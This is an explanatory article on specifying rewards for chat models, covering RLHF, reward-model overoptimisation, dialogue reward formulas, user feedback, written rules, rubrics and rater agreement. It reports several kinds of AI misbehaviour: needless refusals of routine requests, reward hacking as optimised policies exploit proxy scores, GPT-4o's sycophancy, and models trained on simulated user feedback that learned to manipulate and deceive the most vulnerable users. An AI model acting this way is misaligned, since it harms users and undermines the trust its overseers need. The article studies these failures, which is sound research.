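# Reward specification in open-ended dialogue and risk-averse optimisation under reward uncertainty

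## How is a chat model trained on human judgements, and where does uncertainty enter?

Reward specification is the task of expressing what a machine-learning system should do as a number, the reward, which training then maximises. In chess the number can come straight from the rules of the game, but nobody has a rule for scoring replies in an open-ended conversation, so the developers of chat models estimate the reward from human judgements. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant way of fitting language models to what users want. The reward model's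 estimates can be wrong, and training favours high-scoring replies even when the scores are undeserved, so developers have to decide how to handle uncertainty about the reward.

### From a comparison to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 adapted to follow instructions, is a well-documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced the starting model for the later steps. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model-written replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. One sample prompt in the paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

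Suppose that the model writes two replies to it. Reply A makes five concrete suggestions, such as asking for a different project or talking to a former colleague who changed fields. Reply B offers five slogans of the "stay positive" sort. A rater reads both and picks A. The choice by itself contains no number, and it leaves open how much better A is. To get a number, RLHF borrows an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each reply has a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

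$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1. The formula then gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so about 27 in 100 ratings should still favour the slogans. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Fitting a reward model works in the opposite direction, inferring rewards from choices. The reward model is a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. Training raises the probability it assigns to the raters' choices by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss. A rater who picks B adds 1.31, and training on that choice moves the two scores closer together. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 such pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the pairs into one pool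 made the reward model overfit within a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the scores of both A and B leaves every prediction the same. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the training objective described below. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning alone. Scores can be used to rank two answers to the career question, but not to rank one of those answers against a poem somebody else asked for. The InstructGPT team fixed the zero point by convention, so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average.

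### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model exists, training can proceed without a rater reading each new reply. The language model at this stage goes by the name of policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. It writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of replies that scored well. The quantity to be made large is

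$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term, the KL penalty, contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over replies drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalised. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one sort of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the text on which the reward model was trained. The second reason implies that the reward deserves less trust further from that text.

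This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to write the slogans (B) as the concrete suggestions (A), and A's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta$ = 1, the odds of A against B rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the slogans remain more common. With $\beta$ = 0.5 the odds reach 1.8, and with $\beta$ = 0.1 they are about 5,500 to one. Reward errors are exponentiated too, so if the reward model overrates A by half a point, A's odds are multiplied by 1.6 at $\beta$ = 1 and by almost 150 at $\beta$ = 0.1.

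Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to use a reward model, and it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The policy writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The usual formula for the resulting KL distance from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 replies and only about 10 for 60,000. Direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains no separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution so that the policy's own probabilities imply a reward, then fits those probabilities directly to the raters' choices. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the KL penalty.

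### Where the doubt comes from

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer the concrete suggestions and 40 find the slogans more encouraging. Ten thousand more ratings would make the 60 per cent estimate more precise, but the next rater's choice would be about as hard to predict as before. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the judgements themselves. The Bradley-Terry model can represent it, since a 60 per cent preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41.

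Another reply, C, might list nothing and ask the user when the enthusiasm began to fade. If the comparison data contain no similar reply, the reward model still gives C a score, but only by extrapolating. The resulting uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more comparisons could reduce. Hahami and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry reward model that outputs one number per reply provides no measure of its own uncertainty, so a score based on a thousand comparisons looks the same as one based on extrapolation.

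A reward model's errors must come partly from disagreement among raters that no model could predict and partly from gaps in what the model has learned, but an accuracy figure alone cannot separate these sources. When InstructGPT's raters were divided into five groups for a test, reward models predicted the choices of raters from their training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the group left out 69.6 per cent of the time. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum in work of that period at 60 to 75 per cent.

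Several reward models can fit the same comparisons about equally well and still give different scores to unfamiliar text. For example, two equally credible models might both score reply B at 0, which gives them the common zero point needed to compare their scores, while one scores reply C at +2 and the other at −1. Expected-value optimisation chooses the policy with the highest reward averaged over the possible reward functions, so it favours C, which averages 0.5, over B, which averages 0. Risk-averse optimisation gives the bad possibilities more weight than their probability, and with enough extra weight on the −1 it favours B.

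### When the score and the quality part

The choice between those rules matters because of overoptimisation. Past some point, further training raises the reward model's score while the true quality falls. If reward models made only small, random errors, the choice would matter little.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by humans. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted the opposite, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics kept the gist but read "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by stray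 question marks and abuse.

Measuring the effect closely takes far more human ratings than most projects can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

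With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model ($\beta'$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta'$, so the gold score fell only after more optimisation. A KL penalty had no advantage over stopping early, because the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. The team warned that this finding might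 depend on their training settings.

Independent noise in the proxy can explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the true gain is, on average, the proxy gain multiplied by the true reward's share of the total variance. With equal variances, a two-point gain on the proxy corresponds to a one-point gain in true reward, so the true reward still never goes down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving into text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, which makes it mostly an epistemic failure in the terms used above. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy keeps rewarding length well after the extra words have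 stopped helping.

The experiment, now four years old, did not model disagreement among raters, because its gold labels contained no noise. It also could not detect any gap between what people choose and what they actually want, which the paper names as its main limitation. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, so their errors may have overlapped more than a network's errors overlap with a person's.

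The general pattern has held up since. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods with no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Most recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. (For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well; growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly.) Their theoretical model, in which rewards are independent and normally distributed, implies that the KL distance worth covering also grows only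 with the logarithm of the amount of data, so collecting more comparisons pushes the peak back slowly. The labels were again synthetic, although the trend held when enough random noise was added to change a third of them.

In chat models that people use, the suspected symptoms of overoptimisation are milder than garbled summaries. Lambert and Calandra list wordiness, hedging and needless refusals, such as a Llama 2 chat model declining to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine command. They argue that developers too readily take a rising reward as proof of a better model. Their position paper does not measure how much overoptimisation contributes to these symptoms.

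Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, observed that the aim of a conversation is even harder to specify than that of a summary, so trainers have to learn the reward from people. They also observed that learned rewards are unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that optimisation leads the policy to produce such text. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model, but it takes no account of whether the reward model is right about a reply, and it may reduce performance on tasks far from the original training. They proposed estimating the reward model's uncertainty and using it in risk-averse training, though the estimates they obtained were poor. Even with good estimates, trainers would have to decide whether to maximise the expected reward or accept a lower one to avoid replies that might be much worse than their scores indicate.

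## Why can the reward for open-ended conversation not simply be written down?

For some tasks, a few lines of code can supply the reward. If a user asks a chat model for 17 × 24, a program can compare the answer with 408 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) writes this as

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \text{match}(y, \hat{y})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the known correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. For a programming task, the match can be a set of tests that the code has to pass. Developers call these verifiable rewards. They avoid most of the uncertainty described above, because nobody has to judge the answer. However, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out, they work only where there is a correct answer to check against.

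Suppose a user writes, "I'm thinking of leaving my job to go back to university. Is that a good idea?" One good reply sets out the pros and cons. Another asks what the user wants to study, and a third suggests trying an evening course first. These replies share few words, so a program that compares them with a single reference answer will give low scores to good advice.

Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewarded replies for their similarity to a reference answer. They trained language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on open-ended requests, including questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. One reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a reply shares with the reference answer. Another was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the two texts using a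 neural network's representations of their words. GPT-4 rated the replies of models trained on either measure lower than those of the original models.

In one example from Liang and colleagues, the prompt asks for 66 words in support of a petition to save *The Exorcist*, a cancelled television series. One reply runs to 688 words and explains that nobody can save a work of fiction by petition. Another is a 58-word appeal. A human rating gave the long reply 1 out of 5 and the appeal 4, but the similarity measures scored them almost equally (0.06 against 0.08 on ROUGE-L, 0.82 against 0.80 on BERTScore). A general-purpose reward model scored the long reply higher. Liang and colleagues ranked the two correctly with a small reward model trained on ratings of answer quality, so the improvement came from more judgements, not a better formula.

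Even when people agree on what makes a reply good, the criteria can conflict. The user with the university question might want both encouragement and candour, or an answer that is both thorough and short. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) describes a simple case, a "teacher" chatbot meant to convey information. Rewarding it only for how much information it covered made its conversations so incoherent that it did worse than the system it was meant to improve on. Rewarding only coherence made it convey too little. The combined reward worked better than the original system, giving up some coverage for much more coherence, but somebody had to decide how to weigh the two.

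The text of a conversation also leaves out facts that determine whether a reply is good. It may not show whether the user has savings or debts, or whether they have already decided and want reassurance. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that nobody can fully derive what is implicit in a dialogue from what the speakers make explicit. This applies to rewards because a score computed from the text alone cannot depend on facts missing from it. The paper's broader conclusion, that no machine could ever master human dialogue, is hard to maintain now that chat models hold fluent conversations on almost any subject.

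Finally, the effects of a reply may appear much later. The user may need a year to find out whether returning to university was a good idea. Even within a conversation, a reply can be acceptable in itself but still leave the other person with nothing to say.

### Formulas

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to include these later effects in the reward. Chatbots of the time learned to predict the next line of a conversation and often answered "I don't know", which fits almost any question but tends to end the exchange. The team let two simulated speakers talk to each other for up to five turns and gave each reply a reward with three parts:

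$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

The term $r_1$ is high when a reply is unlikely to provoke a dull response. To compute it, the team listed eight dull phrases, such as "I have no idea", and used a separate language model to estimate the probability of each as the next turn. The term $r_2$ discourages repetition. It is the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the numerical representations of a speaker's last two turns, so a similarity of 0.9 gives about 0.1 and one of 0.3 gives about 1.2. The term $r_3$ represents coherence and is high when the reply is probable given the preceding turns and the preceding turn is probable given the reply. The team trained for a high total reward over the whole simulated conversation.

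The reward had roughly the effect the team intended. They compared the new chatbot with one they had trained only for coherence. Judges preferred the new chatbot's five-turn conversations in 72 per cent of comparisons and the older one's in 12 per cent. The judges found the new chatbot's single replies easier to answer (52 per cent against 23), but hardly better overall (40 against 36). Its simulated conversations also lasted longer before they broke down, 4.5 turns against 3.4. That figure is weaker evidence, because the reward already penalised the dull phrases and self-repetition that counted as a breakdown.

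The remaining failures were ones the formula did not cover. In one simulated conversation, the speakers kept giving the name Daniel, asking "How old are you?", answering "Twelve. What's your name?" and starting again. The repetition penalty compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker, which always differed in this loop. The chatbot also changed the subject at times and tended to end replies with a question, an easy way to get an answer that is not on the dull list. Li and colleagues called the problem fundamental. They thought no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in an ideal conversation, and that rewards from people would be preferable. The formula gave an exact score, but the team still had to choose which qualities to include and how to weight them.

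A single measurable outcome, such as the length of the conversation, needs no weights, but whether a higher value is better depends on the system's purpose. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) notes that designers penalise a form-filling system for each extra question and reward a chat system for a longer conversation. The university question could belong to either type of exchange, since one person might want a quick opinion and another might want to think aloud for an hour.

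Microsoft chose conversation length as the measure to optimise for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how its developers added features by trial and error, with the aim of maximising the expected number of conversation turns per session. The average rose from 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the fourth and stayed there through the sixth. Conversations between humans averaged 9 turns in the company's own user study.

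Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate this number. Bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a session, while a useful skill shortens it by giving users what they came for. The researchers therefore averaged the number over millions of users and one to six months, because they expected people to stop returning to a chatbot that only stalled and to come back to one that was useful.

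Averaging over months helps against tricks that drive users away, but it does not catch replies that keep people talking when they would be better off stopping. The longest text conversation in the company's logs lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, over 7,151 turns. To protect users' health, the developers made sessions time out after 30 minutes. They had to add this limit separately because a 29-hour conversation counts as a success by the measure they were trying to increase.

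In *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) produced labels without asking anyone for a rating. They replaced some replies in about 18,000 conversations between people with random lines from other conversations. An original reply counted as +1 and a random one as −1, so an eight-turn conversation could score from −8 to 8. In one altered example, a speaker says he has just watched a horror film and gets the answer "i am good how about you".

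A neural network learned to predict these totals well only when given at least 10 sentences of the conversation, and it did best with 25. This is partly because the labels count the replacements over the whole conversation. Still, the result shows that a reward based on the latest exchange reflects little of the conversation as a whole.

*Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (2019) used the same +1 and −1 as the training reward. At each turn, a chatbot chose from 20 candidate replies, one of which was the original. The researchers trained 100 chatbots on different groups of conversations. All of them improved, but they did much worse on new conversations. The researchers suspected that the training set was too small, since it had only 720 sentences in common with the test conversations.

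With more data the chatbots might have chosen better, but every human reply would still earn the same reward. A kind answer to the university question and a thoughtless one would both earn +1 if people had written them in reply to it. The researchers report that this reward correlates highly with their judges' ratings. That is plausible for conversations that differ mainly in how much nonsense they contain, but the correlation gives little guidance for choosing between two sensible replies.

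### A judge trained on ratings

Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, collected the human judgements that these formulas were meant to replace. Each of five chatbots trained on Twitter conversations talked to itself, starting from 100 different openings. Three paid workers rated each of the resulting 5,000 turns for overall quality from 1 to 5. The workers often disagreed. The median correlation between a pair of judges was 0.403, which Deriu and Cieliebak attributed to the subjectivity of the task.

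They used the ratings to train AutoJudge, an early relative of today's reward models. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the combined human ratings, and 0.54 for chatbots left out of its training. When they used AutoJudge to pick the best of the five chatbots' replies at each turn, people rated the resulting conversations 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot.

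Deriu and Cieliebak then used AutoJudge's score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Over 80 rounds of training, the total reward rose from 21.7 to 37.4, but the conversations became incoherent or useless. The chatbot produced empty replies, repeated itself or gave the same reply to everything, and AutoJudge tended to score such replies highly.

This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured three years later. Deriu and Cieliebak suspected a similar cause, namely that AutoJudge's training data contained no replies of this kind. Picking among the five chatbots' own replies had limited AutoJudge to replies like those in its training data.

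Deriu and Cieliebak tried to repair AutoJudge by adding artificial bad examples to its training data, but its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.50 and the reinforcement learning results did not improve. They also could not tell which features of a reply affected AutoJudge's scores, which they attributed partly to the lack of a clear definition of an adequate reply. The workers had rated "overall quality". Asking for such a rating saves the developer from writing a definition, but each rater must then decide what the phrase means.

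### Signals from users

A company with hundreds of millions of users can also collect their judgements of the replies they receive. Users know facts about themselves that paid raters do not, such as whether they have savings. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, lets users give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, so its answers favoured pleasing users over being honest or helpful. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

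OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on the relative weights of these signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened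 the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user feedback had probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The thumbs data therefore have a smaller role in OpenAI's explanation than in many retellings. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, still considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

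The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. If users reward flattery in training, measuring whether they like the resulting model will not reveal the problem. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

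Controlled experiments show more clearly what this kind of training can do. Williams and Carroll (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways to get good feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

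That pattern is hard to detect from average scores. In a test with 1,000 users, 20 might receive manipulative replies and give good feedback, which would raise the average slightly. The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what the training method can produce but not how often real users would be manipulated. Real users' mistakes may also differ from those of paid raters.

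OpenAI said in April that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, much as Microsoft had done with XiaoIce. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to "Go for it!" might think differently after a term at university. But a long-term measure arrives late, and it mixes the effect of one reply with those of many others and of everything else in the person's life. Relying on user signals makes the user the judge of a reply and brings in facts that the text leaves out, but it is still unclear whether a person's approval at the time is a good guide to what helps them.

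### Written rules

A more direct approach is to write down what the model should and should not do. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, did this for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions with the help of Google Search. They divided the goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 short rules, including one against threatening statements and another against claiming to have feelings or opinions.

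In one task, a rater received one of the rules, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then recorded whether it had. A reward model learned to predict these verdicts for any given rule. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies, and other reward models learned their preferences. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of score to penalise Sparrow for breaking rules and reward it for replies that people liked.

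Raters preferred Sparrow's replies to earlier versions' replies more often than not, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. When it answered a factual question with evidence from the web, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 per cent of the time. Asking raters about one rule at a time also showed the team which rules Sparrow was breaking. A general preference for one reply over another cannot show this.

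The rules still needed interpretation. One rule is "Do not offer financial advice", followed by a note that general questions about investment are acceptable. Suppose the user with the university question asks whether to pay the fees out of savings or take a loan. The rule seems to allow a reply that explains how interest works and to forbid one that recommends the loan. It is less clear whether it allows a reply that explains interest and remarks that most people in this position borrow. Glaese and colleagues reported that raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and that some requirements of good behaviour were ambiguous or incomplete.

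They also wrote that the list would need substantial expansion before use in a real product. They had chosen question answering over casual conversation partly because success is easier to define in question answering. Even so, the 23 rules did not define a helpful reply, and the team relied on raters' overall preferences for that. They also found that training could make some biases worse while improving rule-following. Each rule applies to a single reply, but some harms appear only across many replies. For example, if a chatbot usually assumes that an engineer is a man, each reply may follow the rules even though the overall pattern is unfair.

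Developers now publish much longer documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. To get a reward from such a document, they still need a way to turn its sentences into scores. People can rate replies against it, or a language model can judge which of two replies better fits a given principle, and a reward model can then learn from those judgements.

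OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the April update to GPT-4o, but the update's combined reward signals encouraged it, and no test before release checked for it. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations of whether its models met them.

A principle against sycophancy also leaves a difficult judgement to whoever applies it. A warm reply to the user with the university question may be considerate if the user sounds anxious, but it may also be flattery if the plan is poor. OpenAI acknowledged that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Written rules make a developer's intentions public and narrow the question a rater has to answer, but they do not define the boundary between supportive and sycophantic replies, and they cannot rank every pair of principles for every situation.

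### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a reply, often written for one particular prompt. A language model usually acts as the grader and checks the reply against each criterion. In a simple version, the reward is the weighted average of the results:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* points out that a verifiable reward is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer is correct. A rubric therefore extends the method used for arithmetic and computer programs to questions with many good answers. Unlike the similarity measures, it can also accept replies that have no words in common.

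For the university question, a rubric might have three criteria: the reply gives a clear recommendation, it asks about the user's money and family, and it makes no unsupported claims about job prospects. One reply might recommend going back to university without asking anything, while another asks about money and family and postpones the recommendation. Neither makes an unsupported claim. If the recommendation has a weight of 2 and the other criteria have a weight of 1, the first reply scores 0.75 and the second 0.5. If the question about money and family has the weight of 2 instead, the scores are reversed. The rubric makes the difference between the replies easy to see, but which one scores higher still depends on the choice of weights.

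A weighted average also lets a reply's merits offset a serious fault. A reply that gives a recommendation, asks about money and family, and invents employment statistics scores 0.75 under both sets of weights, the same as the better of the two honest replies. Whoever writes the rubric could give more weight to accuracy or set the reward to zero for any reply that invents a fact. Either change requires somebody to anticipate the problem and decide how serious it is.

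The published results are encouraging for tasks where part of the answer can be checked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions did better than using either type alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss when that answer is correct. For open-ended questions, a method called QuRL takes the criteria for each question from web material, so experts don't have to write them.

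The survey concludes that breaking quality into criteria makes it practical to verify where no correct answer exists. This is true of the individual criteria, since it is much easier to judge whether a reply asks about money than whether it gives good advice, and two graders are more likely to agree. But a reply can meet every criterion and still be poor if the list omits something important or a criterion is easy to meet superficially. For example, adding "Have you thought about money?" to the end of a reply arguably meets the second criterion above but doesn't help the user. The grader is also a learned model, so it may misjudge unfamiliar replies, as AutoJudge did with empty ones.

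A rubric written for a single prompt can be specific in a way that a general rule against financial advice cannot, but what matters has to be decided again for every prompt. If experts decide, the rubrics are expensive and reflect those experts' views. If a language model or a web search supplies the criteria, the views come from a source that is harder to examine.

Each approach reduces a different uncertainty about the reward. A formula specifies exactly how to compute the score, but its designer has to guess which measurable features go with a good conversation. User feedback avoids that guess but depends on what people approve of at the time. Rules and rubrics replace the vague question of which reply is better with narrower questions that are easier to answer consistently, though people still have to use judgement to choose the questions, weight them and decide borderline cases. Li and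 colleagues' chatbot, Sparrow and the April version of GPT-4o all combined several scores into a reward. In each case the developers had no correct balance between the scores to check against, so they could only look at the resulting conversations and ask people whether they were better.

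## How far do human raters agree, with each other and with themselves?

A rating is useful for training only if it depends mostly on the reply and not on who judged it. The usual check is to give the same pair of replies to two people and count how often they make the same choice. In the early RLHF projects, they agreed between 63 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen at random.

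Raters whom the developers had selected and instructed closely agreed more often than crowd workers did. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, and their hired raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training comparisons agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and a second group, whose judgements the team kept out of training, did so 77.3 per cent of the time. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that crowd workers comparing replies to instructions agreed about 66 per cent of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) reported average agreement of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

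How researchers treat ties can shift agreement rates by several percentage points. Suppose two people compare 100 pairs. They agree on 60, disagree on 30, and one of them declares a tie on the remaining 10. Their agreement is 60 per cent if ties count as disagreements and 67 per cent if the researcher drops them.

### What an agreement rate implies

Assume that every pair contains one better reply and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

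$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives $p = (1 + \sqrt{2a-1})/2$. Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 on average for raters who answer by tossing a coin and 1 for perfect agreement, and it equals $2a - 1$ when both answers are equally common.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied $p$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's second group, with each other | 77% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
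| Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, with each other | 73% | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| AlpacaFarm's crowd workers, with each other | 66% | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Anthropic's researchers, with its crowd workers | 63% | 0.75 | 0.26 |

On these assumptions, if each rater is right 84 per cent of the time, taking the majority verdict of three raises accuracy to 93 per cent.

However, pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose 46 of 100 pairs have an obvious winner that everybody picks, and the other 54 are so close that people choose at random. Two raters agree on all 46 and on half of the 54, which again makes 73 per cent. In this case extra ratings add nothing, because everybody already agrees on the obvious pairs and neither reply is better in the close ones.

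The difference affects how to read a reward model's accuracy, such as the 72.4 per cent that InstructGPT's reward models achieved. If raters are right 84 per cent of the time on every pair, a perfect model would match 84 per cent of their choices, and these models fell 11.6 percentage points short. If the pairs are a mixture of obvious ones and ones where raters choose at random, a perfect model would match only 73 per cent, and these models fell just 0.6 points short. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show how much of a model's error is epistemic. Asking ten people about each pair would help to distinguish the cases, because the mixture would produce unanimous pairs and evenly split ones with little in between.

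The formula also fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that raters choose correctly 90 per cent of the time on 80 of 100 pairs, but only 10 per cent of the time on the other 20, where something misleads them. Two raters then agree 82 per cent of the time on both sets, which the formula converts into $p = 0.9$, although the true figure is 0.74. Adding raters brings the majority vote closer to 80 per cent correct, but also makes the 20 wrong answers look more certain.

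### Agreement after filtering

Newer datasets can report much higher agreement, partly because their creators measure it differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes over 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia released for training reward models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed software engineering experience to judge programming answers and a relevant degree to judge science answers. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both replies as invalid.

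The weighted kappa was 0.89. It penalises large gaps between ratings far more than small ones, so two people who each find a different reply slightly better count as nearly agreeing, whereas in the rates above they would count as disagreeing completely.

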